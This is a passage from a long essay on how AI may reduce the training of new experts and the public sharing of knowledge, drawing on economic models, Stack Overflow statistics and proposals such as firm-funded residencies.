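| 180 | 200 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 52 |

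AI that can do half of what an expert does hardly reduces the gain from training, but AI that can do 80% halves it. If that more capable AI also doubles what an expert can produce, training becomes twice as profitable as it was before AI, even though the ratio is slightly below e. So a ratio below e removes the guarantee but doesn't by itself make training unprofitable.

In *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species*, Martinez (2026) reports how Rayo applies this to a law firm. Junior associates skip the menial work, start on more advanced cases and bill more for them. But they finish training sooner, so the partners profit from them for fewer years. "The currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing," Rayo says. The firm still gains from training them if AI raises the value of advanced work fast enough.

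The ratio is hard to measure, but OpenAI's test of office work, *GDPval*, allows a rough guess. GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 70.9% of tasks. If its other answers were worthless, a professional who corrected all of them would raise the total value by a factor of 1.4, far below e. But wrong answers can also do harm. If each failure destroyed 1.2 times the value that a success adds, AI alone would be worth much less, and the ratio would rise to 2.8, just above e. Training should therefore survive best in work where mistakes are expensive, such as medicine or patents, provided employers notice the mistakes and pay for them.

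### Who beginners learn from

Counts of junior jobs can understate the harm from automation. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Enrique Ide of IESE Business School argues that automation can slow economic growth even if every beginner still finds a job, because fewer of them learn from the best experts.

People in Ide's model work for two periods, first as beginners and then as experts. A beginner acquires exactly the skill of the expert she works with. Each expert's project consists of N routine tasks. Machines do I of them and beginners do the rest, so each expert who runs a project employs N − I beginners, which Ide assumes is more than one. Since there are only as many beginners as experts, the weakest experts get none and their methods die out. The best experts pass their methods on to several people each. In the long run:

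growth factor per generation = (N − I)^θ

θ lies between 0 and 1, and is higher when outstanding experts are less rare compared with merely good ones.

In Ide's numerical illustration, N is 2.7, I is 1 and θ is 0.5. Each active expert trains 1.7 beginners, and output grows by 30% per generation. Then AI takes over another 0.5 of the tasks. The best experts now train only 1.2 beginners each, and growth falls to about 10%. The beginners they no longer hire go to weaker experts who previously couldn't attract anyone, so the share of experts who train somebody rises from 59% to 83%.

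In the illustration, output is at first 68% higher than it would have been without the new automation, partly because the machines are twice as productive as beginners. That lead falls to 41% after one generation and 19% after two. After three generations, output is slightly lower than it would have been, and it falls further behind after that.

Beginners would pay to keep their places with the best experts, but they have no money and their wages can't fall below zero. Ide cites the consulting firm McKinsey, which accepts only 0.6% of applicants, as a sign of this limit. Because the best experts can't charge the full value of a place, they have too little reason to keep offering it once a machine does the work better. This can leave the economy as a whole worse off if people value future income enough.

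Automation speeds growth in the same model if it leads the best experts to train more people in total. Machines that need little supervision leave an expert time for more projects. In the illustration, an expert whose projects each need 1.2 beginners instead of 1.7 would have to run 42% more projects to train as many people. The expert could run that many if machines are far more productive than beginners and the remaining beginners don't take up all the time saved. New tasks for beginners also speed growth. Automating tasks that teach nothing does no harm.

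The evidence for this mechanism comes mostly from outside AI. Ide cites research showing that economists who finished their doctorates in a weak job market started at lower-ranked universities and published less in later years. Young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. But nobody has yet tracked where beginners displaced by AI go next.

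Ide chose the numbers in the illustration, including θ, to show how the model behaves, so the three generations are not a forecast. Ide mentions at the end that AI itself could spread the best experts' methods, but the model leaves out this possible remedy. A beginner in a small law firm might learn from AI some of what a leading partner would have taught her. If that doesn't work well, AI developers could find plenty of qualified lawyers but fewer who are good enough to write the hardest test questions.

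### The stock of experience

Catalini, Hui and Wu model the total amount of expertise rather than who holds it. In their equation, people add to the stock of experience S through education, routine work W and simulated practice V. An hour of simulation is worth σ hours of real work. A share d of the stock disappears each year through retirement, forgetting or changes in the work.

Simulated practice can replace lost routine work in this equation, but beginners need more hours of it if the simulator teaches less well than the real job. If they lose 19 of every 100 hours of routine work, they need 19 hours in a simulator that teaches as well as the job, or 38 hours in one that teaches half as well. They also lose the wages for the 19 hours of work, and somebody has to pay for the simulator. Catalini and colleagues call this a change from "learning while earning" to "paying to practice".

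They also use a simplified version that counts education as part of practice:

change in S = W + V − d × S

If W and V stay constant, the stock settles at (W + V)/d. To maintain a minimum stock, a profession needs simulated practice (V) of at least d times that minimum, minus W.

A smaller stock makes AI's work more expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues model the cost of checking a task as the expert's wage times the time until errors show up, divided by the stock, S. If S fell by 19%, checking would cost 23% more at the same wage, and scarcer experts could probably also demand higher wages.

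None of these parameters comes from measurements. Catalini and colleagues assume the form of the equation and the values behind their graphs, and nobody knows σ for a legal or medical simulator. The threshold e in Garicano and Rayo's model follows from how they describe the bargain, not from data on real apprenticeships. The models are useful for working out what would make a shortage better or worse, but they can't predict its size.

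### Why experts can't jointly refuse

Catalini and colleagues argue that experts can't act together to protect their professions by refusing to sell demonstrations and rubrics to AI developers, a problem they call the "Experts' Dilemma". Suppose 1,000 lawyers can write a certain rubric and a developer needs ten of them. The developer gets its rubric unless at least 991 refuse. A single lawyer who refuses loses the fee and changes nothing, so she may as well accept. An agreement to refuse would also have to include lawyers in many countries, each of whom could make money by breaking it.

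Even a successful boycott would leave another source of data. In the model, the knowledge available for automation grows with the hours experts spend directing and checking AI, multiplied by β, the share of that work that digital systems capture. A lawyer who corrects an AI's draft for a client can produce much the same record as a lawyer paid by a developer to correct it. The value of β is also assumed, and contracts or privacy rules could keep it low in some professions.

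The argument is weaker in narrow specialties. If only 12 people can write the rubric and the developer needs 10, three refusals would stop the developer. The argument also assumes that the data will replace experts more than it creates work for them. If better models increased the demand for people to check them, experts would lose little by selling the data and would face no dilemma.

In most fields, developers can probably buy expert data for as long as there are experts. A shortage is more likely to come from experts retiring than from experts refusing to sell their work.

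### How long a shortage takes to appear

A hypothetical profession takes in 1,000 beginners a year. Each needs 10 years to become an expert and then works as one for 30 years, and nobody leaves early. The profession therefore has 10,000 people in training and 30,000 experts. Entry then falls permanently by 19%, the same size as the gap that American payroll records show for young workers in occupations exposed to AI.

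For 10 years the number of experts stays the same, because everyone who becomes an expert in that time started before the cut. After that, 810 people become experts each year while 1,000 retire. Between year 10 and year 40:

percentage fall in experts = percentage cut in entry × (years since the cut − 10) ÷ 30

The number of experts falls to 28,100 after 20 years and 24,300 after 40. The table shows the fall in experts for different cuts in the number of beginners, with dates that assume the cut began in 2023. The 9% row uses the fall in junior employment that Hosseini and Lichtinger found at firms adopting AI.

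| Cut in entry | 2033 | 2043 | 2053 | 2063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| 19% | 0% | 6% | 13% | 19% |
| 50% | 0% | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 100% | 0% | 33% | 67% | 100% |

Even if nobody entered the profession after 2023, it would still have its full number of experts in 2033 and two-thirds of that number in 2043. This delay makes the problem easy to ignore, because a manager who cut junior posts in 2023 may retire before the firm runs short of experts.

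The 19% is not a forecast for any real profession, since many of the jobs it covers never led to expertise that AI developers buy. Real professions also lose people along the way, and some could respond by keeping older experts at work longer. If everyone in the example worked three more years, there would be 3,000 more experts, enough to offset the 19% cut until about 2049.

Employers would notice a gap earlier among people still in training. By 2028, 950 of the 10,000 would be missing, all with less than five years' experience. The gap matters little for AI training, because models can already do much of the grading that junior people are qualified to do, but it matters more to a law firm that needs somebody to run a case under a partner's supervision.

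The quality of new experts could also change before their number does. If beginners learn less when AI does part of the job, a person who becomes an expert in 2028 has spent half her training under those conditions. The first experts to work alongside AI throughout their training qualify in 2033, when the number of experts starts to fall.

In the simplified equation from Catalini and colleagues, the decline starts earlier than in the example above but is slower. If practice falls by 19% and a thirtieth of the stock of experience disappears each year, experience is 5% lower after 10 years, 9% lower after 20 and 14% lower after 40. The decline starts earlier because the equation counts every hour of practice as experience immediately, whereas the example counts nobody as an expert until she has finished 10 years of training. The equation suits skills that build up steadily, and the example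 is more appropriate for work that requires a senior person, such as checking rubrics for a rare disease.

### Whether firms would start hiring again

Friebel, Huang and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the cut would be permanent. In their model, firms have a fixed number of tasks, which junior or senior workers can do. When AI makes workers more productive, firms suddenly have more seniors than they need, so they stop hiring juniors. But the number of seniors follows a simple rule:

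seniors next period = seniors who stay + juniors who acquire the skills and stay

With few juniors, the number of seniors falls until firms run short of them and start hiring many beginners. After a big enough shock, hiring may rise and fall several times. In the long run, the ratio of juniors to seniors returns to its earlier level. Friebel and colleagues call the people who enter during the hiring freeze a "lost cohort", and the beginners who follow them benefit from the shortage of seniors.

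If the 19% cut in the earlier example lasted only five years, the profession would end up short of 950 experts, about 3% of the total. The gap would reach that size in 2038 and, unless firms hired extra beginners, stay there until 2063, when the missing people would have begun to retire. This is much milder than the effect of a permanent cut. But the model's recovery depends on firms still needing seniors and juniors for the same tasks. If AI improved every year, firms might freeze hiring again before recovering from the last freeze.

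Friebel and colleagues find that AI changes the ratio permanently only if it makes juniors learn faster. In the example, if beginners became experts in five years instead of 10, the profession could keep its 30,000 experts with 5,000 people in training instead of 10,000. A fall in junior employment would then not be a sign of fewer experts. But faster learning probably doesn't explain the payroll figures. They group workers by age, so someone promoted early at 24 still counts as a 24-year-old worker. The profession in the example would also still hire 1,000 people a year, whereas hiring fell in the payroll data.

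### Whether AI will still need the missing experts

Ten years is a long time compared with most forecasts of AI progress. Catalini and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI would transform the economy within 12 to 24 months, through systems that combine human knowledge on a scale no person can match. Even if their forecast was five years too optimistic, the transformation would come by early 2033, when the first missing experts in the example would have qualified. Recent progress has also been fast, with the best agent's success rate on paid freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index rising from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months.

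If models can learn without expert judges by 2033, the shortage will come too late to affect their training. Even if they can't, developers are unlikely to run out of experts, because they use very few. Suppose AI training occupies 1% of the profession in the example, or 300 people, full time. Forty years after a permanent 19% cut, those 300 would still be only 1.2% of the remaining experts, though developers might have to pay them more. The loop that Al-Dahle describes therefore seems too slow to hold back AI training in most fields. Small specialties are the most likely exception.

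The same delay becomes a serious problem if AI stalls. Suppose firms cut entry by half in 2023 and learn in 2033 that AI still can't work without experts. They immediately go back to hiring 1,000 beginners a year, but the first of them finish training in 2043. By then the profession has shrunk from 30,000 experts to 25,000. It stays at that size until 2063 unless firms hire more than 1,000 a year. Firms would do best to hire the extra beginners early, while there are still enough experts to teach them.

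The most damaging outcome would be AI that can do a beginner's work for decades but never becomes reliable enough to replace the expert. Firms would have little reason to train beginners, yet hospitals and courts would still need experienced people. This could happen even if AI kept improving in some fields, since progress could stall in law but continue in programming, where tests can score the work. A smaller profession might still cope, because 19% fewer experts could do the same work if AI made each of them 23% more productive. But higher productivity wouldn't help where a second person has to check the first person's work, or where only a few doctors recognise a rare disease.

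Radiology shows how confident predictions can lead a profession towards a shortage of experts. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people "should stop training radiologists now", because AI would soon read scans better than radiologists could. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (2026) contrasts his prediction with the situation a decade later, when the American College of Radiology called staff shortages the profession's biggest challenge. Besides reading scans, radiologists interpret ambiguous results, help plan treatment and take legal responsibility.

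Hospitals kept training radiologists despite the prediction. If American hospitals had stopped in 2016 and started again in 2026, no new radiologists would have qualified between 2021 and 2031, because training takes at least five years after medical school. If careers last 30 years, the profession would have lost about a third of its members by 2031.

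## Whether AI drains the public knowledge it learns from

Hospitals pay radiologists while they train, and data companies pay experts to write rubrics, but AI models have also learned a great deal from unpaid people. A programmer asks on a public website why her code doesn't work, a stranger explains the problem, and both posts stay online for later programmers and AI developers to read. If she asks a chatbot instead, she gets an answer sooner but adds nothing to the public record.

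### The decline of Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, is the best-studied case. People were posting about 60,000 questions and answers a week there when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and about 40,000 a week six months later. The number had already been falling for years, so *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates how much people would have posted without ChatGPT.

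They used four similar sites for comparison. The Russian-language version of Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault serve programmers in countries where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. Mathematics Stack Exchange and MathOverflow cover university and research mathematics, which ChatGPT was still bad at. The researchers fitted an equation to weekly posts on all five sites from January 2022 to May 2023:

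log(posts) = usual level of the site + effect of the week + β × (1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT, otherwise 0)

The effect of the week accounts for anything that changed activity on all the sites, such as a holiday. β is the additional change on Stack Overflow, and its estimated value was −0.163. Since 1 − e^(−0.163) is 0.15, Stack Overflow had on average 15% fewer posts than expected from the comparison sites. The gap grew as more people took up ChatGPT and reached about 25% by the end of April 2023.

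The true effect may have been larger, because some people in Russia and China got around the restrictions and AI may also have reduced posting on the comparison sites. But Stack Overflow was the only site in the study fully exposed to ChatGPT, so the estimate would include anything else that hurt it alone in those months. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) used a different method and found a fall of about 20% within 15 weeks, which makes a statistical accident less likely.

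The site has since almost emptied. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives these counts from its official database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014, the peak | 207,169 |
| November 2022 | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The database leaves out deleted questions, and moderators have had less time to delete recent ones, so the real decline is probably slightly steeper. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives a count of 1,442 questions for July 2026, while Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026) gives 1,304.

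AI did not cause all of this. Questions began to decline around 2014, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead*, and Huxiu blames strict moderators who closed or marked down nearly half of new users' questions. But between the peak and November 2022, the number of questions fell by only about 7% a year. At that pace, people would still have asked about 82,000 questions in September 2026, so the earlier decline accounts for only about a quarter of the loss since ChatGPT. Meanwhile, the share of surveyed developers who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The decline may also have sped itself up, since people have less reason to ask when few others are there to answer.

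The company's head of community replied that critics had mistaken a change in how people access knowledge for a loss of knowledge, according to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). The old answers are still online, and the company sells AI developers access to them. But old answers can't cover faults in software released this year.

### Whether the valuable posts disappeared

In its first six months, ChatGPT appears to have replaced more than the questions that people had already answered many times, whose loss would matter little. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues looked at readers' votes on each post after five weeks and found no fall in the share of badly rated posts. Relative to the comparison sites, posts fell by about 8% among people who had never posted before, 22% among those with 1 to 100 earlier posts and 15% among those with more than 100. The experienced users mostly cut back on answers,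 perhaps because fewer people would see them.

Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Their departure is probably a greater loss for AI training than the missing questions, because the answers contain most of the expertise.

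Over a longer period, basic questions disappeared fastest. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify 54,600 questions about Python, after checking it against questions that four people had classified the same way. Three years after ChatGPT's release, 7% of questions were basic, down from 33% before the release, and 54% were advanced, up from 15% at the start of the period. Basic questions declined mainly on topics that Stack Overflow already covered in depth, which models also handled best.

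The number of advanced questions can fall even as their share of all questions grows. If Python's percentages applied to the whole site, people asked about 16,400 advanced questions in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 2,200 in December 2025, a fall of 86%, while basic questions fell by 99%. Even if every question in September 2026 had been advanced, there would have been 94% fewer advanced questions than in November 2022.

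Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a more encouraging result. Neha Sharma and a colleague, Li, examined 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023 and counted those that combined topics nobody had combined before. The number of such questions rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month, after ChatGPT appeared. People may have used the time they saved on routine problems to try something new. But the increase didn't last, since the site now gets fewer than 1,672 questions a month in total.

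Many of the advanced questions probably disappeared for the same reason as the basic ones: models learned to answer them. A human answer adds little to a model's training if the model could already have given it. Developers would miss the posts that correct a model's mistakes or describe something it has never seen, but nobody has counted how many of those are gone.

### Wikipedia and GitHub

Wikipedia has lost readers, but the evidence that AI has driven away its editors is weak. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each of 2,206 popular articles created since 2020, given only the title. They then compared the articles it imitated well with those it imitated badly, over the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after.

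Among articles up to six months old, the well-imitated ones lost about 29,000 views a month relative to the others. They also lost about 7 edits a month, but the 95% range runs from a loss of 14 to a gain of 0.4, so this drop could be due to chance. Among articles more than ten months old, the effect on edits was close to zero.

Even the result for views is open to doubt. Activity on the well-imitated articles hardly changed while activity on the others rose, so ChatGPT caused the gap only if both groups would have risen together without it. GPT-3.5's training data also ended in September 2021, before the newest articles existed. Many of them covered recent events that were missing from that data, so a chatbot answer would have been a poor substitute.

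*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) compared editions of Wikipedia in different languages. One test found a significant change in edits in four languages, but for three of them, ChatGPT was unavailable where the language is mainly spoken. The number of editors didn't change significantly in most languages. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views of Wikipedia had fallen by about 8% in a year, and Huxiu also describes a lasting fall in visits. Neither report shows what happened to editing, which may react more slowly than reading.

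The two sites probably differ because people contribute to them for different reasons. Someone who posts a question on Stack Overflow wants to solve her own problem, and AI can do that for her. A Wikipedia editor already knows the subject and writes for other people. AI doesn't remove that reason to write, although editors might lose it if fewer people read Wikipedia.

Programmers also solve problems in public on GitHub, a site where they store code, report faults and review one another's changes. *Coding Alone?* (Jiang, 2026) followed about 38,000 freelance developers there from 2019 to 2025. Before AI tools became common, when a developer's output in a quarter was one standard deviation above her usual level, she also commented, reviewed and mentioned others about 0.31 standard deviations more than usual. After mid-2022 the figure was about 0.18. Among 237 developers who answered a survey,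 the change followed the date each said they had started using AI. The link with output weakened more for requests for information and help with errors than for first contacts with new people.

This weaker link doesn't prove that developers talk to each other less overall, since they could be writing more code with the same amount of discussion. Much of that code is public, and models can learn from it. But the public record may lose programmers' explanations of why they chose one solution over another.

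### Private conversations as training data

AI companies may recover some of the lost knowledge from conversations with their users, which can show what problems people have now, including problems with new software. But these conversations usually lack the most valuable part of a Stack Overflow page, which is an answer from someone who knows the subject, corrected by others. In a chat, the only human is often the one who doesn't know the answer. The model answers from what it has already learned, so training on its answer adds little.

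The user's next message can show whether the answer was right, though. A programmer may paste in an error message or write that the code now works. An AI agent that runs the code gets this feedback without the user. Conversations could therefore replace forum posts quite well in programming. They are less useful where the user can't judge the answer. A tenant who follows a chatbot's advice about a deposit seldom comes back to report what the court decided, and a patient may be satisfied with a wrong diagnosis. Corrections from lawyers and doctors would be more useful, where developers are free to train on them.

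Even if private chatbot conversations fully replaced Stack Overflow as training data for AI companies, they would not replace it for the public. Anyone could read Stack Overflow, and any developer could train on it, whereas private conversations belong to the company that runs the chatbot. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues argue that this favours whichever company already has the most users, because its data grow while the public data that competitors rely on do not. OpenAI nevertheless made an agreement with Stack Overflow in 2024 to use its content. This suggests that the archive still had some value to OpenAI despite its very popular chatbot, although the company may also have wanted legal certainty.

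So far, the decline in new public questions has not made models worse at programming. OpenAI's models improved much faster at predicting the company's own code in 2026 than in earlier years, while Stack Overflow was losing most of the new questions it still received. But programming is the field where AI developers can most easily do without these questions, because they have public code, documentation and tests that run automatically.

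### How shared knowledge could collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what might happen if people in every field stopped sharing what they learn. In this knowledge collapse, people stop making an effort to learn until their shared knowledge runs down, whereas model collapse happens to AI models.

Everyone in the model needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge specific to the case, such as a particular patient's symptoms. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that specific knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge. For example, a doctor with a perfect record of a patient's symptoms can't treat the patient if she doesn't understand any diseases.

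Effort produces both kinds of knowledge. A doctor investigates a difficult case to learn about her patient, but she also learns a little about the disease, which other doctors can then use. The economists call this by-product a "thin" public signal. One person's contribution is too small to benefit her noticeably, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work.

AI then offers advice about the specific case. In simplified notation, the precision of what a person knows about her own case is:

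Y = Y₀ + a × e + A

Precision is 1 divided by the variance of a person's error, so a higher number is better. Y₀ is what she knows at the start, e is her effort, a is how much she learns from it, and A is the accuracy of the AI's advice. Each addition to Y helps less than the one before, so when A rises she gains less from her own effort and makes less of it. This is a sensible choice for her, and her decisions improve at first. But she also contributes less to general knowledge, whose precision X changes like this:

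1/X next period = 1/(X + b × N × e) + v

N is the number of people who pool their knowledge, and b is how much each unit of effort adds to the pool. The parameter v measures how much the world changes between periods, which is the only reason knowledge decays in the model. Old knowledge becomes less accurate because new diseases, treatments and financial products appear, not because people forget it.

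Suppose v is 0.1 and X is 5. If people's efforts together add 5 each period, the losses and gains balance and X stays at 5. If they add nothing, X falls to 3.3, then 2.5, then 2. If AI advice halves their contribution to 2.5 and it stays there, X settles at about 3.9. But their contribution may fall further, because with less general knowledge, people can make less use of what they find out about their own cases, so they reduce their effort again.

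### When the collapse happens

Whether this second reduction leads to collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how strongly people respond when effort becomes less rewarding. Collapse can sustain itself only if the elasticity is above 4. At 4, a 10% fall in the benefit of a little more effort would make people cut their effort by 34%.

The number 4 comes from comparing the effort needed to maintain shared knowledge with the effort people choose to make. When little knowledge is left, halving it reduces the effort needed to a quarter. If the elasticity is 2, people cut their effort only to half, which is more than enough for knowledge to recover. If the elasticity is 6, they cut it to an eighth, and knowledge shrinks further.

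With an elasticity above 4, the outcome also depends on how accurate the AI advice is. Below a certain accuracy, a community can keep a high level of shared knowledge if it starts with enough, but otherwise it ends up with none. Above that accuracy, every community ends up with none. With an elasticity below 4, better advice still lowers shared knowledge, but gradually, and knowledge approaches zero only as the advice approaches perfection. In both cases, sufficiently accurate advice eventually leaves people worse off, which is why the economists consider limiting its accuracy.

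The basic model leaves out any general knowledge that AI creates itself. Acemoglu and colleagues add this in an extension on synthetic data, where AI contributes a fixed amount s each period without human effort:

1/X next period = 1/(X + b × N × e + s) + v

Shared knowledge then never reaches zero. In the numerical example, if s is 1, X stays at 2.7 or more even if people contribute almost nothing. More accurate advice still leads people to contribute less, so knowledge can end up well below the original 5. If s were 5, AI would fully replace the human contribution and no knowledge would be lost. The economists expect s to be high where a program can check results, as in games and formal proofs, and low where checking is slow or expensive.

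### Data that never lose their value

In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, AI's success increases the supply of data, because every unit of output adds to the data about that task, whether a person or a machine produced it. The productivity of machines at a task is:

productivity = f × D^η

D is all the data from the task so far, f is a constant for each task, and η is between 0 and 1. If η is 0.5, four times as much data makes machines twice as productive. People do the task until machines become cheaper. After that, the machines' own output adds data, so they keep improving even if no one can do the task by hand.

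How far automation goes depends on how easily the economy can replace the output of one task with that of another. If this is hard, people keep needing the tasks with little data, so data on them accumulate until machines can take over. Full automation follows when the ease of replacement, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, is at most 1/η, or 2 in this example. If the elasticity is higher, production may concentrate on tasks that machines already do well, and people may keep the rest. But if data from each task also help machines with others, directly or through a chain of related tasks, automation still becomes complete in the long run, although the last tasks take a very long time.

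Farboodi and colleagues acknowledge that developers now pay lawyers and doctors to produce training data separately from their normal work. They think this might be a "cold start" problem that would end once AI can do a task well enough to collect data by doing it.

The table shows the assumptions that lead the two models in different directions.

| Question | Knowledge collapse | Data-driven automation |
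|---|---|---|
| Does old knowledge lose value? | Yes, because the world changes | No, because each task stays the same |
| Where does new knowledge come from? | Mainly from people's efforts to learn | From all production, including by machines |
| What happens to the supply when AI improves? | It falls because people make less effort | It rises because output grows |
| What does the model track? | General knowledge that people share | How productive machines are at each task |

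The two models' results depend most on whether knowledge and data decay. If v is zero in the collapse model, shared knowledge can never fall, however little effort people make. Conversely, if data in the automation model lost 5% of their value each year and output stayed constant, the stock of data would level off at 20 years' worth of output. Machines would then stop improving, and some tasks might never become cheap enough to automate.

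The automation model also assumes that machines learn from whatever they produce. This is plausible for a self-driving car, which soon gets feedback on whether it stayed on the road. It is much less plausible for an AI model that writes 1,000 legal letters and never gets feedback on which ones were wrong, because training on output without feedback is closer to recursive training than to learning from experience.

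To test which assumptions fit a particular field, such as law, a developer could stop training a legal model, cut it off from the web and test it on new cases every few months. If it performed as well as before, that would favour Farboodi and colleagues' view that data keep their value. If it got worse, the developer could train one copy on records of the AI's own legal work and another on an equal number of cases that lawyers had corrected. If the first copy recovered as well as the second, AI could supply its own data. If only the second recovered, the field would look more like the one Acemoglu and colleagues describe.

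Both models could also be right about different things. Companies could keep collecting more private data and building better machines while the knowledge people share with one another declines, which is roughly what seems to have happened in programming since 2022.

### Objections to the collapse model

Hollis Robbins objects that the collapse model contains only one kind of person, who lives for a single period and makes an effort only to solve their own problem. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins draws a comparison with human evolution, in which women past childbearing age helped keep their grandchildren alive and passed on what they knew. Senior doctors and engineers have a similar role. They teach because they care about their students or reputations, so AI advice about their own cases gives them no reason to stop. Mathematically, their teaching works like s in the synthetic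 data extension, a steady contribution that keeps shared knowledge above zero.

Robbins is right that even a small group of such people prevents a complete collapse. But a level above zero may still be low, as the example with X at 2.7 shows. Senior experts will also become scarcer if too few beginners learn the profession. AI also affects experts themselves to some extent. On Stack Overflow, experienced contributors answered fewer questions once beginners had another place to ask. Wikipedia's editors, who also write mainly for others, fit Robbins's argument better.

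Kallel and El Louadi make five objections in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a different work from Lovett's despite the similar title. The most damaging is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, on which the collapse depends. It probably varies a lot. Doctors have to keep learning because of licensing rules and the risk of lawsuits, while nobody has to answer strangers' questions online. The collapse in posting on Stack Overflow doesn't show that the elasticity is high, because programmers may work just as hard on problems as before without writing about them in public. Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams that get AI tools at different times, though they admit that this would measure public contributions more directly than effort.

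They also object that the model assumes AI can't create general knowledge, and point to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. This overlooks the extension on synthetic data, but that extension keeps AI's own contribution fixed while its advice gets better. The same progress often improves both, and AI's contribution to mathematics has grown enormously in 2026. If AI's contribution rose quickly enough as its advice improved, shared knowledge would increase. AI could also help people share more, for example by turning a doctor's notes on an unusual case into a publishable report.

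Acemoglu and colleagues also consider the possibility that better AI pools human knowledge more effectively. They find that knowledge still declines if the pooling improves too slowly compared with AI's advice. A larger pool also has diminishing benefits, because in the long run each tenfold increase in the number of people sharing knowledge raises the AI accuracy at which the collapse of knowledge becomes unavoidable by only about the same fixed amount. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) add that an AI which learns from people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them can make those beliefs less accurate if it updates too fast. In their model, systems trained on local or specialised data avoid this problem.

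Kallel and El Louadi also object that the model's two kinds of knowledge are fixed, so it can't count new skills, such as judging a machine's work, that AI may make more common. They add that people have feared new ways of handling knowledge since Socrates warned that writing would weaken memory. Past false alarms are a reason for caution, but AI differs from writing because it can reach conclusions for people instead of only storing theirs. Their fifth objection, that limiting AI's accuracy would be politically unrealistic, concerns the remedy, not whether the problem exists.

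After these objections, a complete collapse of shared knowledge looks unlikely. It requires an extreme response to weaker incentives, no group that keeps contributing anyway, and AI that discovers almost nothing itself. The more modest result is much harder to dismiss. People who learn to solve their own problems also benefit others with what they find out, and AI that solves those problems removes much of their reason to learn. Stack Overflow is a clear example, even though AI has so far improved at programming without it.

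The loss would do more harm where new knowledge comes only from observing the world. Suppose a new drug occasionally causes a heart problem that looks like a common illness. No proof checker or existing text can reveal this. Somebody has to suspect the drug, investigate several patients and tell other doctors. If an AI gives doctors a plausible explanation for each case, they may have no reason to look further. An AI that could compare thousands of patient records might find the pattern sooner than any doctor, but only if hospitals shared the records and somebody had written down the symptoms.

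## Proposed ways to keep producing experts and expert data

Doctors need years of supervised practice with patients to learn to recognise a new drug's rare side effects, and someone has to pay for that supervision. Many proposals for maintaining the supply of experts address who should pay once beginners' routine work no longer covers the cost. Others would change how beginners practise, how AI developers obtain expert data, or how accurate AI's advice is allowed to be.

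### Residencies paid for by firms that automate

Brookings' *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* proposes that law, consulting and other office professions copy the way hospitals train doctors. Residents treat patients from the start, while senior doctors coach them and gradually give them more independence. A junior lawyer trained this way would shadow negotiations, practise courtroom arguments and take over more of each case, instead of spending years reviewing documents. A mentor would go through her choices with her afterwards.

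Firms that automate entry-level roles would pay into an "AI workforce reinvestment fund", which would support residencies across industries. Foundations could pay for shared curricula, but taxpayers would not pay for the training itself.

In the earlier example of ten law firms, each firm gained $15,000 by leaving the training to the others. Suppose a fund charges every firm $20,000 a year and pays out $20,000 for each beginner a firm trains. A firm that trains one gets its money back and gains $30,000 if the others train too. A firm that stops training attracts $45,000 worth of other firms' experts but loses its $20,000, so it gains only $25,000, which makes training the better choice. The fund needs no outside money.

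The example works because every firm pays. Brookings would charge only firms that automate junior roles, and those firms are hard to identify. Firms have cut junior jobs mainly by hiring fewer people, and a firm that leaves posts empty can blame interest rates. A new firm that relies on AI from the start has no junior roles to automate, so it would owe nothing. Charging all large employers avoids both problems, though it also charges firms that hardly use AI.

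Medicine also has the advantage over offices that nobody can practise as a doctor without a residency, whereas a consulting firm can hire anyone it likes. Brookings reports no trial of its proposal, so the best evidence comes from the two schemes it cites as models, American medical residencies and the British apprenticeship levy.

### What Medicare's money buys

Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, paid more than 1,400 hospitals about $22 billion in 2023 to support residents, according to *Graduate Medical Education* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Graduate Medical Education, 2025* (2025) breaks down a similar total. About $6.1 billion, or roughly $52,000 per full-time resident supported, went on direct costs such as the pay of residents and their supervisors. Another $15.0 billion, or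 about $121,000 per resident, covered indirect costs. These are the added costs of care in a teaching hospital, which come partly from the extra tests residents order while they learn.

Hospitals receive the indirect money as a supplement to the basic payment for each inpatient:

supplement = 1.35 × ((1 + residents per bed)^0.405 − 1)

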